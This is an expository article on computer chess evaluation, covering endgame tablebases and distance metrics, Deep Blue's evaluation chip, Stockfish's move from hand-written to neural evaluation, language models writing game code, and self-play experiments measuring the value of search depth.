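Lichess doesn't expect the full set of eight-piece tables soon. In May 2026 de Man, posting as syzygy, released a program that can produce them on an ordinary computer with plenty of disk space (*disk-based 8-piece TB generator*). The first two tables covered six knights against a lone king and four knights against two rooks, neither of which is likely to occur in a game. The full set needs 2,520 tables and would take up an estimated 1.5 to 2 petabytes. De Man doesn't expect anyone to finish it before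 the end of 2030 and estimates that a single machine would need many decades. The 792 tables with exactly one pawn would alone take over 60 years at a month each.

Several people could share the work of computing the eight-piece endgame tablebases, but someone would still have to store them. Koistinen (2026), in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, offered to host two or three petabytes and planned to try computing them that summer.

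### What an exact value leaves out

As in tic-tac-toe, an exact value doesn't record how hard the result is to achieve. The White Doctor opening and the starting position of checkers are both draws, but Black struggles only in the first. In the ninth game of the 1984 world chess championship match, Garry Kasparov reached a position with only one drawing move, bishop to h1. Anatoly Karpov won the game, and analysts took about thirty years to establish that the move draws. The table lists the position as a draw, as it would if every move drew.

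A win can be just as hard to recognise. ChessBase's *cooks and finds with 8 piece tablebases* (2022) gives a position from a youth championship in which Black can force mate in 370 moves. A strong engine with six-piece tables found the right first move within a minute, but rated Black only slightly better. In another, White needs 273 moves to reach a clearly winning position. The white king walks round the pawns and down to f2, then all the way back.

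Because a winning position may have several winning moves, a program that looks only at the result could keep choosing among them and never finish the game. Tables therefore often store a distance as well. Lichess describes three measures:

- Depth to mate (DTM) counts the moves to checkmate.
- Depth to conversion (DTC) counts the moves to checkmate, or to a capture or promotion that keeps the win.
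- Depth to zeroing under the fifty-move rule (DTZ50) also stops at any pawn move that keeps the win. The rule allows a player to claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or pawn move.

They can recommend three different moves in the same position. In this hypothetical example, every move wins and the fifty-move rule never comes into play.

| Winning move | DTM | DTC | DTZ50 |
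|---|---|---|---|
| A: start a forced mate | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B: prepare to capture a pawn | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| C: advance a pawn | 12 | 6 | 1 |

Minimising DTM leads to A, minimising DTC to B and minimising DTZ50 to C. The calculation gives all nine numbers, but the designer has to decide which column the program should minimise. DTM gives the shortest win, while DTC is closer to how people play, since they like to simplify to an easier ending. DTZ50 often produces odd-looking pawn moves, but only it reliably avoids a draw under the fifty-move rule where that is possible.

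The fifty-move rule can also turn a win into a draw, as in the longest seven-piece ending, where White needs 1,034 plies to force a winning capture. Lichess uses DTZ50 for its seven-piece tables and DTC for its eight-piece ones, so a capture that leaves seven pieces also changes the criterion for recommending moves.

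## Evaluation functions written out as code

Endgame tables don't cover the middle game, where a chess program still has to score positions whose exact value nobody knows. According to Schaeffer, who led the checkers project, most game programs relied for decades on simple sums of easily recognised features, because expert knowledge was hard to acquire and programmers gave up some of its quality for speed. Such code is good evidence of the designers' judgement, since anyone can read which features they chose and how much weight they gave each one. It is weaker evidence of how the program plays, because a long and careful routine may almost never change a move, and it takes test games to find out whether it does.

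### Deep Blue: knowledge before speed

IBM's computer Deep Blue first played Garry Kasparov, then world champion, in 1996. The match was level after four games, but by then Kasparov had found the machine's weaknesses, and he won the last two games easily. Feng-hsiung Hsu (1999), who designed the chips (and is not the Hsu who wrote about Shannon's paper), concluded in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* that speed alone was not enough. For the return match, the team's first aim was to put as much chess knowledge as possible on the chip, with speed second. Slides for Hot Chips, a conference on processor design, describe a plan to include every evaluation term from chess books, plus terms for every known weakness of computers.

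The team therefore put its time into chess knowledge instead of further software work that could have made the system two to four times faster.

The 1997 version of Deep Blue had 480 chips and examined about 200 million positions a second. The evaluation function was built into each chip's circuitry, so the team could not change its features once the chips were made, but they could still adjust the weights in software. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu report in their 2002 paper that the function had about 8,000 features and that people set most of the values by hand. The features range from a particular piece on a particular square to complicated patterns. A table with one value for each of the six types of piece on each of the 64 squares already has 384 entries, so the 8,000 features represent far fewer separate ideas about chess.

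Adjustable weights also let the team divide the judgement between people. Hsu only had to know whether a feature was important, so he did not need to play chess well. The team could decide later how important it was. Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster, worked on the project full-time from August 1996, testing and developing its chess knowledge, according to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, an account of the return match. The team kept changing the weights between games of that match, which Deep Blue won by 3.5 to 2.5. Hsu had also made it possible to attach extra circuits that would recognise new features, in case Kasparov exposed a gap that changing the weights could not fix, but the team never used this option.

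### What the chip calculated

Each chip evaluated a position in two stages. The fast evaluation took one clock cycle and covered the large, easily computed terms, such as where the pieces stood and whether a pawn could outrun the enemy king. The slow evaluation took eleven cycles and scanned the board one file (column) at a time. It scored pins, pawn structure, trapped pieces, control of squares and king safety, among other features. Hsu thought the whole function was probably more complicated than any described in the computer chess literature.

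A single term, such as king safety, could be complex. Before castling, the king may end up on either side of the board or stay in the centre. The chip scored the king's safety in each of these three places, taking into account the attacking pieces, the pawns sheltering the king and the squares around it. It then combined the scores, giving more weight to places that were easy to reach and relatively safe. If the scores are −0.1 for the king's side, −0.5 for the queen's side and −0.8 for the centre, with weights of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, the combined score is −0.28. If an enemy bishop then makes castling on the king's side harder and the weights become 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the score falls to −0.53, although the king hasn't moved. A program that scored only the king's present square would not detect this added danger until its search reached an actual attack.

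The slow evaluation took up nearly half the core of the chip, but at realistic search depths only about 15 per cent of positions needed it. In the rest, the fast estimate was already so far from the scores that mattered that the slow terms could not make a difference. Hsu reports that 60 to 90 per cent of the positions in a typical twelve-ply search of every move are unbalanced by more than a pawn, because such a search includes very bad moves. This supports Kaindl's point that most leaves in a full search follow from a blunder. The space a feature takes up in the design is therefore a poor guide to how often the program uses it, though a term that applies to 15 per cent of positions can still decide the close ones.

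Hsu describes one small test that bears on the value of this knowledge. An early chip had a fault that slowed it to roughly the search speed of the best commercial program on a PC. It won all ten games it played against two leading commercial programs. Speed can't explain that result, but the evaluation may not be the only cause, since the chip also had its own rules for extending the search and deciding when a position was quiet.

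### A file that may open

One Deep Blue feature, the potentially open file, shows what a chess player could add to a textbook rule. A rook is strong on an open file, which has no pawns to block it, and hand-written evaluation functions commonly give a bonus for placing one there. But a player who can open a file by exchanging pawns often does better to wait, bring both rooks to the file, and open it when the opponent can't contest it. A bonus for open files alone doesn't reward this preparation.

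Suppose White's pawn on a4 can take a pawn on b5. Black would recapture with the pawn from a6, leaving the a-file open. Each side has one rook on the file. In this hypothetical scoring, a rook on an open file earns 0.4. An extra feature gives 0.15 to a rook on a closed file that its own side can open.

| White's position at the leaf | Rooks on the file | Score without the feature | Score with it |
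|---|---|---|---|
| File opened at once | One each | 0 | 0 |
| Second rook added, file still closed | Two against one | 0 | +0.3 |
| Second rook added, then file opened | Two against one | +0.4 | +0.4 |

The feature stores the result of a plan that the search might not reach. If the search reaches the third position, either version of the program can find the plan. If it stops earlier, the version without the feature gives the same score to opening the file and preparing to open it, so a trivial bonus elsewhere may decide the move. This is a form of Berliner's positive horizon effect, in which a program takes a gain too soon.

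Its weight should also not exceed 0.2 per waiting rook. Otherwise, two waiting rooks would score more than White could get by opening the file, and the program would wait indefinitely.

In the second game of the 1997 match, Deep Blue played a pawn to f4 on move 26, challenging Black's pawn on e5. Chess players call a pawn move that offers such an exchange a lever. Years later, answering a reader's question for US Chess, Benjamin wrote that the move came out of long laboratory sessions in which he steered the machine into closed positions and tried to make it play levers. The team may have set the value of levers "unusually high" to make sure the machine would play them. Deep Blue also prepared the a-file before exchanging pawns there. It advanced its pawn to a4 on move 19, had both rooks on the file by move 25 and didn't exchange pawns until move 36. Benjamin thought that the commercial programs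 of the day would not have prepared the file like this.

The team wanted a certain kind of move and adjusted the weight until the machine produced it, so the weight was probably not anyone's best estimate of what a lever is worth. Someone reading the code would not be able to tell why the team chose that number.

### Stockfish's hand-written evaluation

Stockfish is an open-source chess engine, so its evaluation function was public from the start, and many programmers worked on it. The function added up terms for material, the squares the pieces stood on, pawn structure, mobility, threats, king safety, passed pawns and space. Most of these would have been familiar to Shannon, whose formula already had material, mobility and weak pawns.

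Stockfish avoided the sudden jump in the score that can occur when a program switches from a middlegame formula to an endgame one. It gave each feature two values, added up a middlegame total (MG) and an endgame total (EG), then blended them according to how many pieces were left. Leaving out some adjustments for drawish positions, the score was

$$
\text{score}=\frac{p\cdot \text{MG}+(128-p)\cdot \text{EG}}{128}
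$$

where $p$ is 128 when nearly all the pieces are on the board and falls to 0 as they disappear. Suppose White has an exposed king, worth −90 hundredths of a pawn in the middle game and 0 in the endgame, and a passed pawn, worth 20 and 100. MG is then −70 and EG is 100.

| $p$ | Score for White |
|---|---|
| 128 | −70 |
| 96 | −27.5 |
| 64 | +15 |
| 32 | +57.5 |
| 0 | +100 |

White still gains from exchanging pieces, as a player with an exposed king and a passed pawn should, but no single exchange turns a bad position into a good one. Deep Blue similarly used a table on its chip to adjust the weight of king safety, the penalties for bad pawns and the bonus for passed pawns according to the pieces remaining.

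Stockfish stood out for how its developers chose features and weights. Anyone could propose a change. A system called Fishtest then distributed games between the old and new versions to volunteers' computers, starting with fast games and moving on to slower ones. A statistical test determined when the evidence was strong enough to stop the match. The developers normally kept a change that passed and dropped one that failed, even if it looked sensible to a chess player.

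Testing required many games because most changes had tiny effects. A gain of one Elo point is worth about 144 extra points in 100,000 games, counting a draw as half a point. Even with that many games, the margin of error in Stockfish's tests is about one Elo point either way, and with 1,000 games it would be about ten times as large. No one could detect a one-point Elo gain by watching the program play. People still supplied the ideas, but test results determined which ones were kept. Each weight that was kept reflected both the programmer's original choice and the test results, and the finished code doesn't show how much each contributed.

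The tests measured only whether a term helped this particular program, with its search and its other terms, at these speeds. A correct idea about chess could fail because the search already found the same moves, or because the term took too long to calculate.

### Removing a quarter of the program

In 2020, Stockfish 12 introduced a neural network to evaluate positions. The developers kept the hand-written evaluation but stopped improving it. By July 2023 they were ready to delete it, and the note accompanying the change, *Remove classical evaluation*, explains why. The old function made up roughly 25 per cent of the program's code. It was "probably the best of its class", but it had become unimportant to the engine's strength. The developers had hoped it might suggest new inputs for the network or improvements to the search, but it had done neither.

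By then the program used the hand-written evaluation function only when a large difference in material had nearly decided the game, because its speed mattered more than its inaccuracy in those positions. The developers tested deleting it in three matches of 100,000 games each.

| Match | Wins without the old evaluation | Losses | Draws | Change in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24,916 | 25,592 | 49,492 | −2.35 |
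| Second | 25,010 | 25,512 | 49,478 | −1.74 |
| Third | 25,673 | 26,162 | 48,165 | −1.70 |

A quarter of the code therefore added about two Elo points, or roughly a quarter of a percentage point in the score of a match. The size of a routine can be a poor guide to its effect. The features did matter before 2020, when every score Stockfish produced came from them. The matches measured what the features added to a program that already had a network and used them only in lopsided positions.

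All three matches also showed a small but real loss, but the developers removed the code anyway because they judged it no longer worth maintaining. Ronald de Man, posting as syzygy (2023) in *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, called the decision a judgement call by the maintainers and thought it fair to disagree with it. Test games could measure the loss, but somebody still had to decide whether a simpler program was worth losing two Elo points.

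The Chessprogramming Wiki dates the removal of the hand-written evaluation function to Stockfish 16, but that version came out on 30 June 2023, before the removal. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20230713-0619* (2023) records a clean-up of the leftover code on 13 July. The first release without the function was Stockfish 16.1, in 2024, according to Stockfish's release notes. That release also added a second, smaller network for positions that are easy to decide, which was the last thing the old function had been used for. The note on the removal had suggested that deleting the old code might lead to something like this.

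### What "one pawn" means

Programs with evaluations written as code usually gave their scores in pawns or centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). A score of +100 centipawns meant that White's advantages were equal to one extra pawn in the program's evaluation. The unit was natural as long as a person had set a pawn to 1 and weighed everything else against it. A network doesn't need this reference point, and an extra pawn was never a fixed advantage, since it may win easily in one position and be useless in another.

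Stockfish kept the name centipawn but changed the definition. A score of +100 now means that the engine has a 50 per cent chance of winning from that position against itself, in test games with a minute for each side plus 0.6 seconds a move. The developers fit a curve to the results of many such games. In a simplified form, the chance of winning from a score of $x$ is

$$
W(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{(a-x)/b}}
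$$

where $a$ is the score at which the chance is one half and $b$ says how gradually it rises. Rescaling the scores so that $a$ equals 100 gives the new centipawn. The chance of losing is $W(-x)$, and the rest are draws. The table uses $b=25$, which is only an illustration. In Stockfish's model the fit also depends on how much material is left.

| Score | Win | Draw | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 96.4% | 1.8% |
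| +50 | 11.9% | 87.9% | 0.2% |
| +100 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.03% |
| +200 | 98.2% | 1.8% | Almost 0% |

A 50 per cent chance of winning is a large advantage here, because nearly all the other games are draws. With a draw worth half a point, White can expect about 75 per cent of the points.

Shannon thought a large score should go with an easier win but had no way of checking how much easier. Stockfish's scale measures this for one kind of player. Two beginners who reach a position scored +100 won't win and draw in the proportions the scale gives, and neither will a different engine. The scale also doesn't affect the program's moves. The search uses internal scores, which the program converts to the scale only for display. A graph of Stockfish's evaluations can therefore change from one version to another even if the program's assessment of the position hasn't changed.

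### Language models as authors

A language model can now write the code instead of a person. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game in ordinary English and records of five plays of it. The model wrote a Python program that listed the legal moves, carried them out and recognised the end of the game. The researchers then used Monte Carlo tree search to choose moves, with 1,000 simulations per move. They tested this method on ten games, including four invented for the experiment so that their code could not be in the model's training data.

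The researchers tested the rules automatically by comparing each predicted position with the recorded one. They returned any errors to the model for correction and repeated the process until every test passed or the model had used up its budget. For ordinary tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, this took two calls to the model on average.

The researchers also asked the model for an evaluation function, which they call a value function. They gave it the description of the game and the finished rules code, and asked for a function that returns the exact result at the end of the game and an informative estimate everywhere else. Here they had no correct answers to test against, so they didn't ask for corrections. The model wrote several functions, each in one attempt, and the researchers held a tournament among programs that used them. A program that used none could also be included. Like Stockfish's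 developers, they used games to choose among written proposals, though on a far smaller scale.

Two functions that the model wrote for a bargaining game show the judgement it supplied. The players divide a set of items, and each knows only what the items are worth to them. The model wrote one function after seeing records that included the hidden information and the other after seeing records without it. Both start from the assumption that a player can expect half the total value, but they treat the opponent's offer differently, and nothing in the rules favours either method. Suppose all the items together are worth 10 to a player who last asked for a share worth 8, and the opponent now offers a share worth 4. The first function starts from the larger of the offer and half the total, which gives 5. The second takes the midpoint between the offer and the player's last demand, which gives 6.

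The second function also makes no allowance for the greater risk of refusal that comes with a larger demand. When the opponent is about to reply, it scores the position at whatever the player has just demanded, so a demand for everything scores 10 and a demand for half scores 5. A reader can find this flaw in a few minutes, but how much harm it does is harder to judge, because the search may look far enough ahead to reach the refusal.

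The written functions made no difference in most of the games. Lehrach and colleagues found an improvement only in bargaining and in a generalised tic-tac-toe with 36 squares, so they used the functions only there. In bargaining, the improvement was significant when the program moved second.

Matches against a search that had the true rules but no value function give a rough check on whether the written function helped. In generalised tic-tac-toe, the model's code had reproduced every test position correctly, so the main difference between the players was the written function. The program that had it won 125 of 200 games and lost 75. In Connect Four, where the rules code was equally accurate and neither side used a value function, the score was 97 to 103. Chance alone would rarely produce a score as uneven as 125 to 75 over 200 games, so the function probably helped.

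In backgammon, the model's rules matched 99.93 per cent of the test positions, but the program using them lost 185 of 200 games to the search with the true rules, even though the paper's summary describes the two as similarly good in every perfect-information game. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) concludes that accuracy on randomly played games doesn't show that rules code is good enough for a search to use. Random players may seldom reach a situation that a rare rule covers, so an error in that rule can go undetected in the tests and still mislead a program that is trying to win.

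*Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) trains smaller models to write game code. The required functions cover the moves, players, observations and final rewards, but don't include an evaluation function to score unfinished positions. Without one, a search can estimate a position by playing random moves to the end of the game and averaging the results. Lehrach and colleagues did this wherever they had no useful value function, using ten random games for each new leaf.

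Random games need no opinion about corners or open lines, but they don't avoid judgement. They prefer positions in which random players do well. In the tic-tac-toe position where X holds two opposite corners and O has the centre, O loses by taking another corner and draws by taking an edge. If both sides then play at random until someone wins or the board is full, the results for O are:

| O's move | O wins | Draws | O loses | Average score |
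|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 53.3% | 10% | 36.7% | +0.17 |
| Edge | 50% | 10% | 40% | +0.10 |

The random games favour the losing corner, as the open-lines formula did. A tree search would correct the mistake after enough simulations, because X's forced win is only four plies away.

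## Matches that vary the search or the evaluation

The code of an evaluation function shows what its programmers believed about the game, but not how much those beliefs matter compared with the search. To measure that, programmers change the search or the evaluation in one of two copies of a program and have the copies play each other, ideally for thousands of games. Changing only the search depth varies the amount of calculation while keeping the judgements the same, and changing only the evaluation varies the judgements while keeping the search method the same. The separation is rarely perfect, because a slower evaluation leaves less time for searching.

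Comparing single moves is quicker than playing matches, but the results are harder to interpret. *Playing Chess with Limited Look Ahead* (Maesumi, 2020) describes an engine that barely searches but recommends moves as strong as Stockfish's in about 83 per cent of sample positions. At that rate it would play about seven weaker moves in a 40-move game. Some of them might do no harm and one might lose the game, and a match would show their effect.

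### From a score to a rating difference

Elo turns the score of a match into a difference in rating. If a player scores a fraction $w$ of the possible points, the difference is

$$
D=400\log_{10}\frac{w}{1-w}
$$

A score of 64 per cent therefore corresponds to 100 points, and 76 per cent to 200.

Short matches measure differences in playing strength very imprecisely. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) uses $\sqrt{w(1-w)/n}$ as the standard error of a score $w$ over $n$ games. If one copy of a program scores 75 per cent in 20 games, the 95 per cent range is 56 to 94 per cent, which corresponds to an advantage of about 42 to 477 Elo points. With the same score over 3,000 games, the range is about 177 to 206 Elo points. The formula treats two draws as a win and a loss, so it somewhat overstates the uncertainty when there are many draws, but 20 games are still too few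 for a precise estimate.

### One ply deeper

Ken Thompson began this kind of experiment in 1982 with Belle, then the world computer chess champion. Versions of Belle whose search depths differed by one ply played each other in 20-game matches, and the deeper version rated 246 points higher on average. Other programmers repeated the experiment over the next fifteen years.

| Year | Program | Depths in plies | Games per match | Games in all | Average gain per ply |
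|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Belle | 3–8 | 20 | 100 | 246 |
| 1983 | Belle | 4–9 | 20 | 300 | 217 |
| 1990 | Hitech | 4–9 | 16 | 1,056, shared with Lotech | 195 |
| 1990 | Lotech | 4–9 | 16 | 1,056, shared with Hitech | 232 |
| 1996 | Phoenix | 3–9 | 20 | 120 | 228 |
| 1997 | The Turk | 3–9 | 80 | 480 | 200 |

Belle's strength rose almost in a straight line as it searched deeper, which was a surprise. Nobody doubted that the deeper version was stronger, but almost everyone expected each extra ply to help less than the one before, as it did in Othello and checkers.

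Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997), in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess*, argued that the returns from deeper search do diminish, but that chess programs searching up to nine plies made so many errors that match results did not show it. A rough calculation shows how that could happen. Suppose the shallower copy makes a losing mistake on 4 per cent of its moves, and the deeper copy avoids all of them. Over 60 moves, the shallower copy makes at least one such mistake in 91 per cent of games. If the rate at the next depth is 2 per cent, the figure is still 70 per cent, so the match result changes much less than the benefit per move, which has halved.

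Heinz wasn't convinced by their evidence and thought none of the earlier experiments had enough games to settle the matter. He estimated that each match needed at least 1,000 games and ran seven such matches with Fritz 6, a leading commercial program. To check the set-up, he first had two identical copies play 2,500 games at eight plies. White scored 51.4 per cent, so the opening book didn't favour either side much. The last column of the table gives the share of decisive games that the deeper copy won.

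| Depths | Games | Deeper copy wins | Draws | Deeper copy loses | Elo gain | Share of decisive games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 3,000 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 159 | 81% |
| 7 against 6 | 3,000 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 169 | 85% |
| 8 against 7 | 3,000 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 137 | 81% |
| 9 against 8 | 2,500 | 43.7% | 45.3% | 11.0% | 118 | 80% |
| 10 against 9 | 1,050 | 41.3% | 48.5% | 10.2% | 112 | 80% |
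| 11 against 10 | 1,050 | 38.5% | 51.3% | 10.2% | 101 | 79% |
| 12 against 11 | 1,050 | 35.7% | 52.4% | 11.9% | 84 | 75% |

Heinz found with 95 per cent confidence that the gain was not constant over the whole range, but couldn't establish the shape of the decline. Haworth later recalculated the confidence levels in *Self-Play* and found them better than Heinz had reported.

Most of the decline comes from an increase in draws. The deeper copy lost about as often at twelve plies as at seven but won less often, and it won close to 80 per cent of the decisive games in each match until the last. The falling Elo figures therefore don't mean that the extra ply had stopped affecting the program's choice of move. Heinz cites an experiment in which the program Crafty searched 347 positions up to 14 plies deep. From the ninth ply onwards, each additional ply still changed its preferred move in 15 to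 17 per cent of positions, though the new move was not necessarily better.

The Stockfish project's *Useful data* page extends the measurements to 18 plies. The second ply is worth 170 points and the third only 92. The gain then rises unevenly to a peak of 191 for the eighth ply and falls to 52 for the eighteenth. Althoefer (2010) noticed a similar pattern in programs that choose moves by playing random games, where extra effort can help less at the very bottom of the range as well as at the top. Stockfish's seventeen steps add up to about 1,950 points without any change in the evaluation function. This total probably exaggerates the value of depth against other opponents, since a deeper copy finds most of what the shallower one finds and a little more.

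The depth setting in these matches describes the main loop of the search and not how far each line goes, because Stockfish cuts most lines short and extends a few. Stockfish 17.1 finished a twelve-ply search of the starting position after visiting 34,187 positions. If every position had 20 moves, alpha-beta would have to examine at least 128 million leaves to search twelve plies in full. Kominek, in *tests of stockfish1.9.1 against new stockfish with a single core*, found that a fixed twelve-ply setting played slightly worse than a limit of 32,768 positions per move.

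Another test supports this. Stockfish normally looks for the single best move, but a user can ask for the best two. Asking for two makes the program 46 points stronger when depth is fixed at 18 plies, because it examines more alternatives before choosing, but 97 points weaker when thinking time is fixed. Depth experiments don't change the program's rules for leaving out moves, so the matches measure the value of more calculation under one set of rules.

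### Random numbers at the leaves

Deeper search can improve play even when the evaluation contains no knowledge of the game. Beal and Smith (1994) scored every leaf with a random number. At one ply this amounts to choosing moves at random, but the program's play improved rapidly as the search went deeper.

Part of the deeper search's advantage could have come from checkmates, which it finds whatever numbers it assigns to the other leaves. To rule this out, Beal and Smith had the opponent search just as deeply but score all unfinished leaves zero, according to *random evaluation perturbation factor* by Althoff, Isenberg and Claessens. The opponent therefore also found the mates, but otherwise moved at random. It lost badly, and by more as the depth increased.

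The improvement comes from the number of moves each side has. With random scores, a two-ply search already favours moves that leave the opponent few replies. A three-ply search also favours moves that leave its own side many moves to choose from, because the best of many random numbers tends to be high.

Suppose White can choose between two moves, A and B. After A, Black always has two replies and White always has four moves. After B, Black always has four replies and White always has two moves. The program gives each leaf a random number between 0 and 1.

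1. At one ply, each move has one number, so White picks A half the time.
2. At two plies, Black takes the lower of two numbers after A and the lowest of four after B. The lowest of all six is on B's side four times out of six, so White picks A 67 per cent of the time.
3. At three plies, White will take the highest of four numbers after A, which averages 0.8, but only the higher of two after B, which averages 0.67. Black then chooses the lowest of these results, from two after A and from four after B. The final scores average 0.71 for A and 0.41 for B, and White picks A 88 per cent of the time.
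4. At four plies, White picks A about 98 per cent of the time.

In the third step both moves lead to eight leaves, so the difference between them comes from which player chooses. A preference for mobility therefore emerges even though the evaluation function has no mobility term.

Levene and Fenner, in *The Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees with Random*, prove a general version under the simplifying assumption that, after each of White's moves, all positions at the same depth have the same number of moves. The search is more likely to pick one move over another if it never gives Black more choice at any later stage, never gives White less, and differs in at least one of these stages. When one move gives both players more choice, the result can depend on which random scores are possible. In their three-ply example, one move allows Black two replies and then White three moves,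 while the other allows Black one reply and White two moves. The search slightly favours the first move if the only possible scores are 1 and 2, but favours the second if there are three possible scores.

The theorem describes which moves the program will prefer but doesn't establish that they are good. Levene and Fenner have to assume separately that mobility helps, and they cite Hartmann, who found a strong correlation in chess games between how many moves players had and how often they won. Levene and Fenner also show that searching deeper can reduce the chance of choosing a good move, since a move that restricts the opponent now may have the opposite effect later. In a game where the player with more moves usually lost, the same program would presumably play worse as it searched deeper.

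Hermann Kaindl asked Beal whether the experiment also helped to explain why minimax works with ordinary evaluations. In Kaindl and Beal's *An Answer* (1994), Beal replied that it did. He expected the effect in essentially all games that people like to play, except Go in its simplest form, because both players choose from nearly the same empty points and the number of these points falls steadily whatever they do. He thought adding the captured stones to the random score might restore the effect, but he hadn't tried it.

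Beal also distinguished the effect from an explicit mobility term such as Shannon's, which counts moves only at the leaf. Random numbers reflect the choices available at every level of the tree, so he suspected they might do better than a leaf count in very deep searches, but this remained a hypothesis. He also thought the effect could be useful in learning, since a program that started with no knowledge of a game would still have some basis for improvement long before its games reached a result.

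Some later repetitions of the experiment were less careful. A contributor to the forum thread *Questions for the Stockfish team* objected that Robert Hyatt's informal version left real mates and draws in the search. A program that avoids mate and heads for a draw when its score is negative already has some skill, so the random numbers can't explain all of its results.

### Search against knowledge

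In *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited*, Junghanns and Schaeffer (1997) start from two extremes, perfect knowledge without search and exhaustive search without knowledge. Every interesting game falls between them, and more of either can make a program stronger. From experiments in chess, Othello and checkers, they conclude that the steady gains in strength reported for each extra ply of search in chess are misleading, because they reflect peculiarities of chess and its programs rather than the general relation between search and knowledge.

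If search and knowledge can replace each other, a program that knows less should gain more from an extra ply. The Hitech team's 1990 experiment seems to show this. Lotech, which was Hitech with some of its knowledge removed, gained 232 rating points per ply, compared with 195 for Hitech. I wouldn't put much weight on the difference, because the matches were only 16 games long. Guid and Bratko (2007) used three programs to analyse over 40,000 positions from grandmaster games, and found that the pattern of diminishing returns from deeper search depended on the quality of the evaluation function and on how good the position was for one side.

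Knowledge also takes time to compute. Stockfish's present evaluation saves time by updating the previous calculation after each move instead of starting again. When the developers switched this shortcut off, positions got the same scores, but the program's speed fell from 1.29 to 0.70 million positions a second. It lost about 68 points in games with a minute a side plus 0.6 seconds a move. For small changes, the developers estimate that 1 per cent of speed is worth 2.1 points in ten-second games and 1.4 in one-minute games. A new feature that slows the program by 3 per cent must therefore improve its choices by more than six points in the faster games, or about four in the slower ones, to be worth adding.

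Fruit, an open-source engine by Fabien Letouzey, is a well-known example of a program that succeeded with a simple, fast evaluation. It came second in the 2005 World Computer Chess Championship. This is consistent with the idea that a faster evaluation helps by allowing deeper search. The result shows that a program could play at that level without an elaborate evaluation. It doesn't show that Fruit's evaluation was better than its rivals', because their searches also differed and a championship has only a few games.

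### From Stockfish 11 to Stockfish 12

Stockfish 12 replaced most of the hand-written evaluation with a neural network. The project later played versions 7 to 15 against each other with five seconds a side plus 0.05 seconds a move. The table shows each version's gain over the previous one on three sets of opening positions. The first set, called UHO, gives one side an advantage from the start so that fewer games end in draws.

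| New version | UHO | noob | 8moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 96 | 97 | 87 |
| 9 | 47 | 50 | 40 |
| 10 | 57 | 64 | 56 |
| 11 | 32 | 31 | 24 |
| **12** | **174** | **217** | **174** |
| 13 | 71 | 78 | 65 |
| 14 | 77 | 75 | 67 |
| 15 | 74 | 50 | 42 |

The jump at version 12 is far outside the margin of error, which is about four points for each version's rating. But the developers also made other changes between versions 11 and 12, as the node counts show. To search the starting position to 30 plies, Stockfish 11 visited 80 million positions. The last version before the network, which still used a hand-written evaluation, visited 41 million, as did Stockfish 12. The search had therefore become much more selective before the developers added the network, and the network hardly changed the count.

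Searching fewer positions to the same depth doesn't translate directly into Elo, since a more selective search can also miss more. The page also doesn't give a match between the last version with a hand-written evaluation and Stockfish 12, which would separate the network's contribution from most of the rest. Versions 8 to 11, which all had hand-written evaluations, gained between 32 and 96 points each on the UHO openings. If the other improvements in version 12 were worth a similar amount, which is a guess, the network contributed about 80 to 140 of the 174 points.

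Even so, it probably understates how much better the network's scores were, because the network also had to make up for a slower search. On the same model of processor, the last version with a hand-written evaluation searched 2.30 million positions a second, while a 2023 version with a network searched 1.29 million, though the two figures come from different tests.

One can also express the jump as thinking time. A 20 per cent difference in time was worth about 40 points to Stockfish 11 on the UHO openings. If that rate held for larger differences, version 11 would have needed a little over twice as much time to catch up with version 12. The rate doesn't hold indefinitely. In an older test at one minute a side, eight times as much time gained 218 points, or about 73 per doubling, roughly half the rate extrapolated from the five-second games.

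A better evaluation may make search less valuable. Older measurements on the UHO openings support this, with the gain from 20 per cent more time falling from 40 points for version 11 to about 25 for version 15. A newer set of measurements shows much less of a trend, with gains of 34 points for version 11, 32 for version 15 and 29 for version 17.1. The margins of error in the newer set are between four and ten points, so the question seems open.

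The size of these gains also depends on the openings. Stockfish 17 beat version 14 by 164 Elo points in one-minute games from UHO positions, but by only 72 from the more balanced noob positions, where most games are draws. The project therefore also measures how much extra time the weaker version needs to match the stronger one. Version 14 needs about six times as long in ten-second games and sixteen times as long in one-minute games, though the largest handicap tested in the one-minute games was eight times. By this measure, longer thinking time widened the gap between the versions, while the Elo figures stayed the same or fell.

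### Adding exact endings

Endgame tables allow a cleaner experiment, because they add correct information without changing the evaluation of any other position. Stockfish's *Syzygy tablebases* page explains that when the search reaches a position in the tables, the program looks up the result. If the game itself has reached one, the program first discards every move that would give away a win or a draw, and then searches the remaining moves.

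The project measured how much each of ten versions gained from six-piece tables, in games of ten seconds a side plus 0.1 seconds a move. The margin of error is about 1.4 points.

| Stockfish version | Gain from six-piece tables |
|---|---|
| 6 | 14.5 |
| 7 | 15.6 |
| 8 | 15.8 |
| 9 | 16.5 |
| 10 | 16.2 |
| 11 | 15.8 |
| 12 | 7.2 |
| 13 | 11.1 |
| 14 | 7.3 |
| 15 | 2.7 |

The gain hardly changed over six versions, even though the program became more than 200 points stronger between versions 7 and 11 alone. It then halved when the network was introduced. The simplest explanation is that the network scored endings, or the positions leading to them, well enough to avoid many of the mistakes that the tables used to correct. But the gain rose at version 13 instead of falling steadily, and the search was also changing, so the network may not explain the whole drop.

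A later test with Stockfish 17.1 found no measurable gain from the tables. Over 50,000 games, the copy without them won 13,671, lost 13,853 and drew the rest. This puts it 1.26 Elo points behind, with a margin of error of 1.46, so the tables may have helped very slightly or not at all.

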